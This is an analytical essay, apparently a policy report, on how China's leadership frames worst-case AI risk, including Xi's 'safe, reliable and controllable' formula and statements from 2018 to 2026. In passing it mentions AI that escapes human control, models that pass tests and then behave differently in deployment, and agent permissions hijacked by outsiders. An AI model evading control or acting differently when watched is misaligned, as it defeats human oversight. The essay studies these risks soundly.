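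The two metaphors can also be combined, with competition between countries as the grey rhino and the accident it leads to as the black swan. A writer for Tsinghua CISS (2025), a security research centre at Tsinghua University, describes how experts and officials at one conference after another agree on the risks of AI and sign declarations, after which countries go back to competing. The writer does not mention a grey rhino, but this is Wucker's pattern of a visible danger that people neglect. It also resembles the Xinhua reporter's account of inequality, in which a neglected problem produces surprises. Ding's remark fits this version best. This version would require limits on the competition as well as robustness at home, though a government that expects its rivals to race anyway could accept the whole argument and keep racing.

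Many people think of loss of control over AI as something that scientists have described in advance but that probably will not happen. Taleb called rare, extreme events that people can at least partly anticipate "grey swans", but the Party did not adopt the term. Risk analysts speak of a tail risk, a low-probability outcome so severe that it can dominate a decision. Taken strictly, the Party's two metaphors do not cover such a risk when it is foreseen, because a grey rhino is probable and nobody foresees a black swan. Neither metaphor helps an official decide how much to spend on preventing an unlikely catastrophe.

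Under the looser Chinese usage, which Du followed in defining a black swan as just an improbable event with a huge impact, officials could take Xi's warning about black swans to include an AI system that nobody can stop. But Xi asked only for vigilance about black swans, which requires very little. He used "guard against", the verb that calls for action, only for grey rhinos.

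## Extreme scenarios: which disasters the leadership prepares for

Xi tells officials to practice extreme-scenario thinking (*jixian siwei*, 极限思维), which means preparing for the most severe case conceivable. The Chinese officials and scholars who explain the phrase mostly have in mind a conflict with the United States. An AI system that nobody can stop would also naturally come under this phrase if the leadership counted it among its worst fears.

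### What the phrase adds to bottom-line thinking

Extreme-scenario thinking can seem redundant, because bottom-line thinking already tells officials to start from the worst. Jin Canrong, who teaches international relations at Renmin University of China, distinguished the worst case from the extreme case in an interview with the state-run newspaper Global Times (2023). He described the worst case as something like a massive geopolitical crisis or another global financial crisis, while the extreme case "means the danger of war". Other writers distinguish the two less sharply. Goodrich (2024), in *China's Evolving Fortress Economy*, quotes Party commentary that explains extreme-scenario thinking as planning for the worst, which barely distinguishes it from bottom-line thinking.

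Xi has spoken of "extreme situations" (*jiduan qingkuang*, 极端情况) since April 2020. Party commentators later used this expression to explain extreme-scenario thinking, which is a separate term. At a meeting on the economic response to COVID-19, Xi called for a domestic supply system that could sustain itself at critical moments and keep the economy running normally in extreme situations. He wanted important products to have at least one alternative source.

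In finance, holding the bottom line means preventing a crisis. Xi and his economic adviser Liu He also planned for what happens after prevention fails. In April 2020 Xi asked what would still work if foreign supplies had already stopped. Liu, who was on his way out of office, lowered the standard in November 2022, writing that in extreme situations the economy should be able to keep circulating "at a middle level".

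### From the pandemic to the storm

Xi was using storm imagery before the pandemic. In September 2019 he warned younger officials at the Central Party School that the tests ahead would only grow more complex, and that China might even meet storms beyond imagination. He then drew a lesson from the shock of COVID-19 about dependence on foreign suppliers. At the April 2020 meeting he also wanted other countries to depend more on Chinese supply chains, so that China could deter them from cutting it off. That October he told the Central Committee that stronger domestic demand would help keep the economy basically running and society stable in extreme situations.

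In October 2022 Xi brought the storm metaphor into the Party's most authoritative kind of speech, the report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years. Kewalramani (2024), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, compares it with the 2017 report, in which Xi described a period of strategic opportunity with bright prospects and severe challenges. In 2022 he said that opportunities and risks existed side by side, and that the Party had to be ready for "high winds, choppy waters, and even dangerous storms". Kewalramani attributes the change mainly to a worsening external environment. In March 2023 Xi accused the United States of trying to contain and suppress China, a criticism he rarely makes by name.

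The Chinese text of the 2022 passage pairs the storm metaphor with bottom-line thinking alone. On 30 May 2023, the Central National Security Commission held its first meeting since the Congress, and its readout repeated the metaphor but added extreme-scenario thinking to bottom-line thinking. English translations obscure the addition by using almost the same phrase for both terms. The English version of the 2022 speech translates bottom-line thinking as "worst-case scenarios", while CNN (2023) used "worst-case-scenario thinking" for extreme-scenario thinking.

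### AI in the May 2023 readout

The sentence on extreme scenarios, in the fourth paragraph of the readout of Xi's meeting, addresses the whole "national security front", meaning everyone who works on security. The readout mentions AI two paragraphs later, in a list of five tasks: to safeguard political security, improve the security governance of networks, data and AI, build a national system for monitoring and warning of risks, develop national security law, and strengthen national security education.

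The first sentence does not grammatically govern the second. Each has its own verbs, and the paragraph between them deals mostly with the external environment and the methods of security work. In a looser sense, an instruction to the whole security front covers all its tasks, but that includes security education as much as AI. The text neither singles out AI nor describes an extreme scenario involving it. The list also groups AI with networks and data, which suggests that the drafters were at least as concerned with cybersecurity and control of information as with dangerous models.

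Chinese coverage also kept the subjects apart. Newsgd's *Xi highlights key national security tasks*, an English-language report from Chinese state media, covers them in separate paragraphs. When the Global Times article turned from war to AI, it quoted Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, who said China would embrace such technologies and make the best use of them.

Some Western reports linked AI and extreme scenarios much more closely. On the same day as the Party's warning, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) quoted both this statement and the line on extreme scenarios, and said the Party's warning followed the scientists'. It did not claim that one caused the other. But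 the Los Angeles Times ran the same story as *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI*, a headline that presents AI as the reason for the whole call.

The readout does not support that link. It contains nothing about extinction, the scientists' statement or AI escaping control. The timing also makes a response very unlikely. The commission met in the afternoon in Beijing, when it was night or early morning on the American east coast, and it approved documents that officials must have drafted beforehand. The Associated Press story included a stronger line, about keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable, which it took from *Beijing Youth Daily* and attributed to the meeting. That line closely follows a remark Xi made in 2018 and is also missing from the readout.

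### The disasters people attach to the phrase

Jin gave Global Times an unusually specific extreme scenario, naming the actors, the trigger and the result. Donald Trump would return to the White House, pull American resources out of the war in Ukraine and use Taiwan to provoke China. Lai Ching-te, whom Jin called a radical secessionist, would win Taiwan's election, and he and Trump might "recklessly cross the bottom-line" and force China to settle the Taiwan question for good. Both men won their elections in 2024, but no war over Taiwan has followed. The meeting's readout offers no comparable scenario for AI.

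Taiwan was the usual example of an extreme scenario. In Global Times' *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), Li Wei, of a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, applied extreme-scenario thinking to Taiwan and the South China Sea. Chinese observers in the same report expected the new early-warning system to cover fields such as finance, energy and military security. American officials understood the phrase in much the same way. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *June 13 2024 Hearing Transcript* (2024), Commissioner Sims opened a hearing on Chinese stockpiling by saying that growing challenges to China's ambitions had compelled the Party to prepare society for extreme scenarios.

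Other extreme scenarios fall short of war. Goodrich describes a November 2020 essay in which a Central Party School professor expected tariffs, financial sanctions and measures to hold back Chinese science, led by the United States. The professor's example of an "extreme situation" was other countries freezing or seizing China's assets abroad. In September 2023 Xi told officials in the north-east, a major farming region, that grain supplies had to be sufficient in normal times and dependable in extreme situations. These dangers could also occur together. A war over Taiwan would probably bring sanctions, and a naval blockade would threaten imports of food and fuel as well as chips.

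Officials use the phrase for natural disasters too. A July 2026 article on Xi's maxims for flood control credits him with both bottom-line and extreme-scenario thinking when he ran the coastal province of Zhejiang more than twenty years ago. According to one maxim, it is better to take precautions ten times and find nine of them needless than to be caught unprepared once. Before Typhoon Bavi made landfall in Zhejiang that month, the province moved more than 2.68 million people, suspended classes at 12,154 schools and kindergartens, and stopped work on 830 building sites.

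The typhoon is the best evidence that extreme-scenario thinking can apply to threats other than foreign enemies, and that officials will accept many false alarms. But Zhejiang is one of the Chinese provinces that typhoons hit most often. Forecasters could predict this one, and the schools could reopen once it had passed. An official who delayed an AI system because of an accident that had never happened would have much less evidence to justify the decision, and could not say when the danger would be over.

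### What China has prepared

China is making large preparations for a cut-off from foreign supplies. Goodrich reports that the 2024 budget included 1 trillion yuan (about US$140 billion) in very long-term bonds, the first of several issues, to fund major national strategies and "security capabilities" in key areas. These areas included grain storage, water, energy, strategic minerals, national reserves, data security and supply chains. The 2021–2025 Five-Year Plan had already called for larger oil and gas reserves, plants that turn coal into liquid fuel, and six regional centres for emergency management.

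Goodrich takes this spending as evidence that Xi really expects a greater risk of conflict, since Xi would hardly spend so much money and political capital otherwise. He considers whether Xi exaggerates foreign threats to strengthen his own control, but points out that Xi was already firmly in control before he began talking so much about extreme situations. The argument is fairly persuasive, though the bond figure overstates the cost of preparing, because "major national strategies" is a broad category and building reservoirs and storage depots also creates jobs.

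The grain figures are weaker evidence. The government's 2025 white paper on national security reports that China harvested more than 650 million tonnes in each of the ten years to 2024, and passed 700 million in 2024. The government also keeps a minimum of 1.8 billion *mu* of farmland (120 million hectares). These figures measure output and land rather than stocks. The run of large harvests also began about five years before Xi spoke of extreme situations, so he was giving an existing policy a new justification.

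The leadership has moved beyond stockpiling chips to replacing foreign suppliers. In March 2024 the state planning agency reported progress in making the supply chains for semiconductors, software and industrial machinery more secure. The concern extends beyond economic planners. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, called for greater technological self-reliance and better ways to counter sanctions.

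### The white paper and the new Five-Year Plan

*China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), the State Council Information Office white paper that gives the harvest figures, does not use the phrase "extreme-scenario thinking." It repeats Xi's pairing of black swans with grey rhinos and calls for bottom-line thinking to keep risks from spreading and adding up. It uses "high winds" to refer to geopolitical challenges. The word *jixian* ("extreme") appears in a vow that no "extreme pressure" from abroad can shake the Chinese people. The phrase "extreme-scenario thinking" may have been omitted because some Chinese scholars equate it with war and the white paper was also published in a bilingual edition.

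AI appears in several places, but never in the same sentence as bottom-line thinking. One passage groups it with quantum technology and biotechnology as a source of risks that are hard to foresee and could even reshape global security. Another calls for a system to supervise and assess AI security, on the principle of giving development and security equal weight. A third puts AI among the technologies in which China must become self-reliant.

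The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, begins from a similar view of the world. In the text printed by northnews.cn (2026), the paragraph on the international situation lists conflicts, protectionism, "hegemonism" and fiercer great-power rivalry as dangers, and the technological revolution as one of the conditions in China's favour. It mentions neither AI nor extreme-scenario thinking. The contents list of the plan's outline, Xinhua's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026—2030年）规划纲要*, includes four chapters on national security: the security system, economic security, public safety and social governance. None of their titles mentions AI, though titles are only weak evidence of what the chapters cover.

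China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* summarizes an analysis by Chen Xiangyang, a researcher at Li Wei's think tank. Chen includes AI among ten emerging fields of security. He describes an American "technology war" against China and sees China turning from a follower into a frontrunner in AI.

### What this means for AI

If the extreme case is being cut off from foreign technology, preparing for it is a reason to develop AI faster. Xi came close to saying this in June 2023, when he told officials in Inner Mongolia to rely on advanced, home-grown science and technology, and said a strong domestic economy was meant to keep the country running in an extreme situation. The white paper lists China's dependence on others for some key technologies among its current risks, and says that "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全). On that view,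 each month a company spends testing a model before release itself weakens security, because it leaves China exposed to American pressure for longer.

Chen Xiangyang, however, thinks the new plan stresses security partly to correct officials' old habit of putting development first. The white paper's call for AI supervision would also slow some projects if regulators enforced it strictly. But the white paper treats supervision as ordinary regulation and doesn't discuss what would happen if it failed, whereas Xi asked in 2020 what would happen if foreign supplies failed.

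Some of what China has built for a siege would also help in an AI disaster. Grain reserves and regional emergency centres are useful whatever caused the emergency. Self-reliance could help too, but it could also put the same few domestic AI systems into more factories, banks and power grids, so that one failure would spread further.

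## "Safe, reliable and controllable": what Xi has said about AI

Xi's standard demand is that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The phrase was already in the State Council's national AI plan of July 2017. Xi used it at the Politburo's study session on AI in October 2018, at another session on AI in April 2025, and before a foreign audience in Shanghai in July 2026. It describes the condition AI should be in, whereas when Xi talks about storms and extreme scenarios, he is asking officials to imagine a disaster. How much the phrase demands of officials depends mostly on what "controllable" means.

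### Safe and reliable

*Anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so translators of the formula have to choose. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), of the October 2018 readout, uses "secure, reliable, and controllable". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" when it translated the April 2025 readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The context doesn't make clear which sense is meant, since in 2018 Xi put the phrase at the end of a sentence about AI's potential risks, the interests of the people and national security.

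"Reliable" (可靠), which gets the least attention of the three words, ordinarily means that a system does what its users expect each time they use it. In the July 2026 speech, Xi shortened the formula to "safe and controllable" (安全可控) when he introduced his point about risk. He used the full version later, but the official English text (Xi 2026, *Full text*) translates it as "safe, secure and controllable", so English readers don't see "reliable" at all. The word matters for loss of control because an AI system might pass its tests and then behave differently in use, which is one of the ways researchers expect to lose control of it.

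The word "controllable" appears in every version of the formula, including a longer one in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced to foreign governments in October 2023. The initiative calls for AI technology that is safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. A Xinhua commentary of 19 July 2026 that explained Xi's Shanghai speech to Chinese readers quotes this longer version.

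### Controllable by whom

"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) can mean that people can direct and stop a technology, that the state can supervise those who make and use it, or that China can build and maintain it without foreign suppliers. Xi has applied the word to AI without saying which he means.

In the Chinese readout of the April 2025 session, Xi calls for mastering high-end chips and basic software and for building AI hardware and software that are "independent and controllable" (自主可控). CSET translates the phrase as "autonomously controllable", which an English reader could mistake for a remark about machines that govern themselves. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of the session by invited specialists, the editor explains that *zizhu* (自主) clearly means free of troublesome foreign dependence or interference. Three paragraphs later in the readout, Xi uses "controllable" again, this time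 to describe AI itself, in the formula "safe, reliable and controllable".

A system can meet one of these demands and fail the other. A model that a Chinese company trained on Chinese chips with Chinese software would be "independent and controllable" in the supply-chain sense, even if it resisted being shut down and nobody controlled it. An American model with a dependable off switch would be under its operator's control, but it would not meet the supply-chain demand.

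Two of the specialists read the 2025 language as mostly about foreign pressure. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute called the passage on chips a direct response to what the leadership probably sees as "an existential threat from falling behind on AI development". AI researchers usually use "existential threat" to mean human extinction or something close to it. Kevin Neville, an independent researcher, said "controllability" and "self-reliance" both reflect pressures that include American controls on semiconductors. His reading fits "independent and controllable" well, but it fits "safe, reliable and controllable" less well, because Xi used that phrase in a paragraph about laws, ethics and emergencies.

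The case for reading the formula as a call for state control rests mostly on Xi's 2018 remarks. In the same paragraph as the formula, he asked officials to use AI more deeply in public security, to build AI systems for government decision-making and to improve "social governance", the Party's term for managing society. A government that relies on AI for these purposes needs to control those systems. This reading is an inference from context, as Xi did not make the connection himself.

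*Kekong* is also common in Chinese diplomacy. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said he wanted disagreements between China and the United States to be *kekong*, meaning that both sides would keep them under control.

The phrase Xi used in Shanghai, "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), removes some of this ambiguity because it specifies that humans should be in control. It cannot refer to independence from foreign suppliers, since people run those companies too. But it does not specify which people should have control, so it could describe a system controlled only by the Party's leaders, by a court or by a company.

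### Six statements from 2018 to 2026

The table compares the main public statements. All are Xi's own remarks except the Third Plenum decision, which the Central Committee adopted under his leadership.

| Date and occasion | Audience | Wording on risk | New element |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018, Politburo study session | Top leaders, and officials through the readout | "Potential risks"; AI must be safe, reliable and controllable | Starting point of the comparison |
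| July 2024, Third Plenum decision | The whole Party and government | Oversight systems to ensure AI safety | A formal commitment to build institutions |
| April 2025, Politburo study session | Top leaders, and officials through the readout | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; the same three words | Technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, as one set of systems |
| 17 July 2026, World AI Conference | Foreign dignitaries and the public | "Inherent and secondary risks"; misuse; the same three words | A safety bottom line, human control, measures against loss of control |
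| 24 September 2026, White House talks | Trump, and the public through the readout | Misuse; people must keep control of AI technology | Prevention of misuse jointly with the United States |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen meeting | Trump, and the public through the readout | AI "safety risks"; AI always under human control | Coordination with the United States on AI safety |

### From 2018 to 2025

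The 2018 readout is overwhelmingly about development. Xi called AI a "lead goose" technology, one that pulls others along, and said China had to be in the front ranks of AI theory and "occupy the high ground" in core technologies. One sentence near the end covers risk and the next covers law, ethics and social questions, both in a paragraph mainly about public services.

By April 2025, the readout had a whole paragraph on risk. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, noted in the DigiChina forum that such high-level documents often give safety a sentence or two. They also believed it was the first time the leadership had called AI's risks "unprecedented". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considered the readout Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns up to then, and expected new regulation soon. Wagner and Zhou were less sure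 that anything would speed up, because China's technical standards agencies already had detailed work plans.

Helen Toner of CSET was struck instead by how little had changed. The readout mentions "rapid progress" in AI, but not large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can). The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialized in computer vision and pattern recognition, not in the kinds of AI then advancing fastest. Toner acknowledged that Chinese regulators had been busy with generative AI, so the leaders plainly knew about it.

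Singer and Toner are each right about a different part of the text. Xi spoke more strongly about the size of the risks, but he did not describe any of them. Wagner and Zhou found it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems, because Chinese standards bodies and security experts were increasingly writing about those dangers.

The practical change was also smaller than it appears from the two readouts. Xi had already asked for monitoring and early warning in 2018, in a part of his speech that the readout omitted. Wagner and Zhou point to similar mechanisms in official ethics guidelines from 2021 and a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan. The most significant addition to Xi's own instructions was emergency response, which prepares for accidents that monitoring and warning fail to prevent.

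How much Xi would need to plan for AI risks depends partly on his goals for the technology. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in the same forum that China expected to compete with the United States by using AI across the economy, not by racing to AGI. If so, its leaders would have had little reason in 2025 to plan for losing control of an AGI they were not trying to build. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought that policy-makers tacitly supported AGI, as long as it was economically useful and had "basic safety mechanisms". On Costigan's account, the leadership would want some protection against loss of control but would not hold back on AGI for fear of it.

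### The speech of July 2026

In Shanghai, Xi described the problem in terms that an AI researcher would recognize. Near the start of the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (Xi, 2026), he asked how people should get along with machines once they begin to think, and how to ensure *anquan* once algorithms take part in decisions. Risk was the second of the four points he then made, after openness and innovation and before cultural diversity and global governance.

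On risk, Xi said that AI should be a "trusted tool" for humanity. He asked countries to take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), roughly those that arise within the technology and those that follow from its effects on society. He said they should build systems of law, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, hold a firm safety bottom line, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. He did not specify in the speech whether the bottom line would forbid a particular kind of system, set a standard that developers must meet before release, or only require that nothing go badly wrong.

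Most of this came from the April 2025 readout, in which Xi told Chinese officials to build the monitoring, warning and response systems he was now recommending to every country. His description of China's own work was nearly identical too, with the same list of laws, policies, norms for using AI and ethical principles, and the same three-word formula at the end. In 2025, however, officials were to "speed up" (加紧) the drafting and improvement of these rules, while in 2026 China was "continuously improving" (不断完善) them, which sounds less urgent. He also left monitoring, warning and emergency response out of the list of China's work, though he had little need to repeat them after recommending them to every country.

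Immediately after calling for human control, Xi said that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching" the concept of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. The Xinhua commentary on Xi's speech connects this to technical barriers and the politicization of scientific cooperation, terms China usually uses to criticize American export controls. Xi was therefore asking for more control over AI systems and fewer restrictions on trade in AI technology. These aims are compatible if the danger comes mainly from careless developers, whom each government can regulate at home, but harder to reconcile if it comes from powerful systems spreading to people who cannot manage them. Xi's first point, which encourages open source, raises the same difficulty, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded.

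The best-known image in the speech compares AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse that covers a thousand *li*, about 500 kilometres, in a day. Xi wanted it to run both fast and steadily. The commentary adds that making AI trustworthy does not mean putting it in shackles. Like Ding Xuexiang's comparison of safety to the brakes of a car, the image presents safety as something that helps a country go faster, though neither image suggests when a government should stop.

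Xi mentioned loss of control in the closing lines. In the Chinese text, he said that the faster AI advances, the more accurately countries must set its direction, the more precisely they must judge how much to regulate, and the more promptly they must improve measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). The official English version mentions AI's "staggering speed" and then lists the demands separately. The Chinese wording ties the strength of precautions to the pace of the technology, which is closer to a rule for action than anything in his earlier public remarks on AI. But he did not say what pace would be too fast, or which measures should follow.

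He also did not say what would count as losing control. In the commentary, the Xinhua reporters write of preventing AI from getting out of control and harming human welfare. The dangers they list are biased algorithms that widen the digital divide, feeds that trap people in a narrow range of information, and the abuse of data. People can cause all of these serious problems with systems that follow instructions exactly. If the reporters understood Xi correctly, "loss of control" covers much more than machines that nobody can stop, and may not centre on them. But the reporters may just have chosen familiar examples for a general audience.

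### What Xi said to Trump

Xi repeated the call for human control in Washington two months later. In his White House address on 24 September, he said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to develop and manage AI well, and to ensure that its development "is always under human control" (translation of the full text, quoted in The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). In Shanghai he had applied the phrase to AI itself rather than to its development. A government can control AI's development by deciding who may build what, even if it cannot stop a particular system once it is running. The difference may only be a speechwriter's choice, since in the talks that followed Xi spoke of human control over "AI technology".

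In those talks he used a more administrative word, *guankong* (管控), which combines "manage" and "control". Xi used the same word in November for how the two countries should handle disagreements they could not yet settle. The foreign ministry's English version, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), is simply "AI must be kept under human control". The ministry also reported that Xi proposed continuing talks on AI's risks and benefits and working together to prevent its misuse. CBS News (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the leaders agreed on a channel for AI safety.

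The Business Times described the summit as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. In his published remarks, Xi does not go that far. The ministry attributes the strongest statement in the Chinese readout, that AI "concerns the future of humanity", to Trump, who had written that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". As Stan noted, the White House had not published its own account by the following morning, so the wording attributed to both leaders came from Beijing.

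In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi repeated his exact wording from July. According to the Chinese readout, he called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's *anquan* risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This time the official English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), translates *anquan* as "safety". In the Chinese version, the sentence on AI comes at the end of a long paragraph on Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. Xi does not mention loss of control in the published accounts of either meeting with Trump, and the Shenzhen readout does not mention misuse.

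A small difference in vocabulary shows how much each side controls its own wording. According to CBS News, the White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". In the November readout, Trump speaks of cooperation on "super intelligence" (超级智能), but Xi still says "artificial intelligence".

### The words that are missing

Xi's four worst-case terms (bottom-line thinking, extreme-scenario thinking, black swan and grey rhino) do not appear in the Shanghai speech, the Chinese readout of April 2025, or the readouts of the two meetings with Trump. The speech uses "bottom line" once in the ordinary sense of a limit, which the April 2025 readout does not. DigiChina's English translation of the 2018 readout contains no equivalent of any of the four terms. This is slightly weaker evidence, because translators render the Chinese terms in several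 ways, but the translation does not refer to a worst case in any wording.

In his speech at the welcoming ceremony in Washington, Xi mentioned AI and also used the phrase "bottom line", but not about AI. He said the bottom line that China and the United States must hold was no conflict and no confrontation.

Party writers were still using the terms "bottom-line thinking" and "extreme-scenario thinking" where they considered them suitable. On 20 July 2026, three days after the Shanghai speech, China Information News (2026) printed the Xinhua article that credits Xi with both kinds of thinking in defending Zhejiang against typhoons.

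Xi may have avoided these terms in Shanghai because they belong to his instructions to officials and would have sounded alarming or obscure to foreign guests. That cannot explain their absence in April 2025, when he was addressing the Politburo. However, the April text is only a summary, and its drafters may have cut the terms, as Xinhua cut the black swans and grey rhinos from its readout of his January 2018 speech. The Shanghai text is complete, so the two sources have different weaknesses, and the absence of the terms from both is moderately good evidence that Xi has not made a habit of using them to discuss AI.

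Xi's published speeches and readouts about AI do not refer to bottom-line thinking, although he did bring up AI in a January 2019 speech about the doctrine. An official who wanted to apply it to a runaway AI system would have to make the connection and define the worst case without his guidance.

### Better technology or a different audience

Between 2018 and 2026 Xi kept the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" and still presented AI mainly as a source of growth. He also began to describe the risks more strongly and to mention a set of safety systems, human control and loss of control. The technology improved greatly over these years, and from July 2026 his main statements on AI risk were also addressed to foreigners. Either change could explain the new language.

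The two Politburo sessions help to separate them, because both had the same audience and produced the same kind of text. Xi's public language became stronger between the 2018 and 2025 sessions, though no foreigners attended either. Between the sessions, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the Chinese company DeepSeek produced models that impressed people around the world. The United States also tightened its restrictions on chips, but that explains the passage on independent hardware better than the one on emergency response. In Shanghai, Xi himself cited AI's rapid progress as the reason for stronger precautions.

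The phrase "always under human control" was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which China wrote for other governments. Eighteen months later, the Politburo readout had only "controllable". In the Shanghai speech, Xi likewise used the three-word formula for what China does at home and "human control" for what all countries should do. The phrase therefore looks more like China's established diplomatic language than a conclusion the leadership reached in 2026.

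"Loss of control" fits that explanation less well. Xi had used the term at home in January 2026, at the Politburo session on future technologies, six months before he applied it to AI in Shanghai. He then left it out of his published remarks to Trump, when AI was more advanced than in July. He also doesn't always warn foreign audiences about AI. He told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific forum only about its benefits on the same day he asked Trump to help keep it under human control. Because the technology was the same and both audiences were foreign, the difference must come from the occasion. Trump leads the only country Xi treats as China's equal in AI, while many of the forum's members are potential customers for Chinese systems.

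State media promoted the human-control language heavily at home, which they would have had little reason to do if it were meant only for foreign audiences. State television used Xi's line as its headline, and the Chinese military's news site ran his words under the same headline. On 29 July the Party committee of Jishou University, in inland Hunan province, studied Xi's full speech, including the sentence on loss of control, as the first item of its meeting.

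Still, these officials were studying advice to other countries. When Xi spoke to ministers and provincial leaders in January 2026, the foreign press reported his remark that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation" (Tom's Hardware, *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*, 2026). That one remark does not show whether he also warned them. A published order from Xi telling Chinese officials to keep AI under human control, and setting out what to do if they could not, would be much stronger evidence of a change at home than reprints of the Shanghai speech.

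## Whose catastrophe: the Party's security or humanity's survival

Chinese texts on AI name three things to protect from the worst case: the rule of the Communist Party, the nation and its people, and humanity as a whole. An AI system that nobody could stop might destroy all three. Most other dangers threaten one far more than the others, and measures that protect one can put another at risk.

### How to tell which one a writer means

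Writers concerned with Party rule usually refer to "political security" (政治安全), "institutional security" (制度安全) or "ideological security" (意识形态安全). Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used all three terms in a September 2026 article on AI in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. He wrote that hostile forces were using deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) translates him as saying that this "poses a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security".

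When the concern is the nation and its people, the usual phrases are "national security" (国家安全), "the people's interests" (人民利益) and "public safety" (公共安全). The People's Daily essay of 16 June 2026 opens with Xi's 2018 call to safeguard "the people's interests and national security". "National security" is ambiguous because, under the Comprehensive National Security Concept, it includes political security. An official who protects it may be protecting the public, the Party or both.

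Texts about the risk to humanity mention "the fate of all humanity" (全人类命运), "human welfare" (人类福祉) or "common security" (共同安全). The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's government issued in October 2023, says that the governance of AI "bears on the fate of all humanity". It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "social systems". China's own social system is socialism under the Party, so the document also defends Party rule.

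The Party does not accept that these aims compete. The 2025 white paper on national security has a heading that presents the security of the people as the doctrine's purpose, followed immediately by one that puts political security in first place. The two fit together if the Party governs on the people's behalf, as it claims to. Readers therefore cannot tell from the vocabulary alone which aim the Party would choose if they conflicted.

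### The case for regime security

On one reading, the leadership's worst case for AI is the loss of Party rule, and "human control" in practice means control by the Party. The doctrine supports this reading by making political security the basis of every other kind of security. Binding rules are better evidence than the doctrine because companies have to obey them.

China's first binding rules specifically for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the country's image or undermines social stability. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and false information. The rest of the article deals with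 matters such as discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing and spreading it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Article 17 requires the provider of any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability" to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm.

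Article 17 is the strongest evidence for the regime-security reading. It requires an assessment for any service that could influence or organize the public, whatever else the model can do. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could train a model capable of helping to design a biological weapon, and use it internally, without coming under these rules. Many AI researchers expect the danger of losing control of AI to begin with such internal use.

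Two European specialists read China's early approach in roughly this way. Rebecca Arcesati and Rogier Creemers each comment on four translated Chinese documents in *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024). Arcesati describes "cumbersome regulatory obligations" that officials were turning into technical standards, partly to keep chatbots from producing politically undesirable answers. Creemers, of Leiden University, concludes that China's approach to new technology treats risk management as a first priority, particularly where "threats to regime integrity" are involved.

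Chen's article suggests that the priority had not changed by 2026, at least in his ministry. He told readers to recognize the risks and "hold the bottom line" (守牢底线), and the Chinese text reproduced by the financial site JRJ, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), sets out six risks in order:

1. Political security, through rumours and propaganda
2. Automated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
3. Espionage and leaks of data
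4. Foreign monopolies and restrictions on technology
5. Disruption of social governance, including opaque algorithms and unclear responsibility for automated decisions
6. A transformation of warfare

AI escaping human control is not among them. Chen mentions two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that cyberattacks are becoming fully automated, but he presents that ability as a weapon for countries and organizations. He also warns about "Lobster" (龙虾), an open-source tool for running AI agents that became hugely popular in China in early 2026. He worries that outsiders could take over its permissions on a user's device, or that it could leak sensitive information. In both examples, the danger is that the wrong person controls the AI.

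Chen's ministry catches spies and guards against subversion, so his list partly reflects his job. The 2023 rules also have a more ordinary explanation. Regulators wrote them just as chatbots were reaching the public, when their output was the most visible problem.

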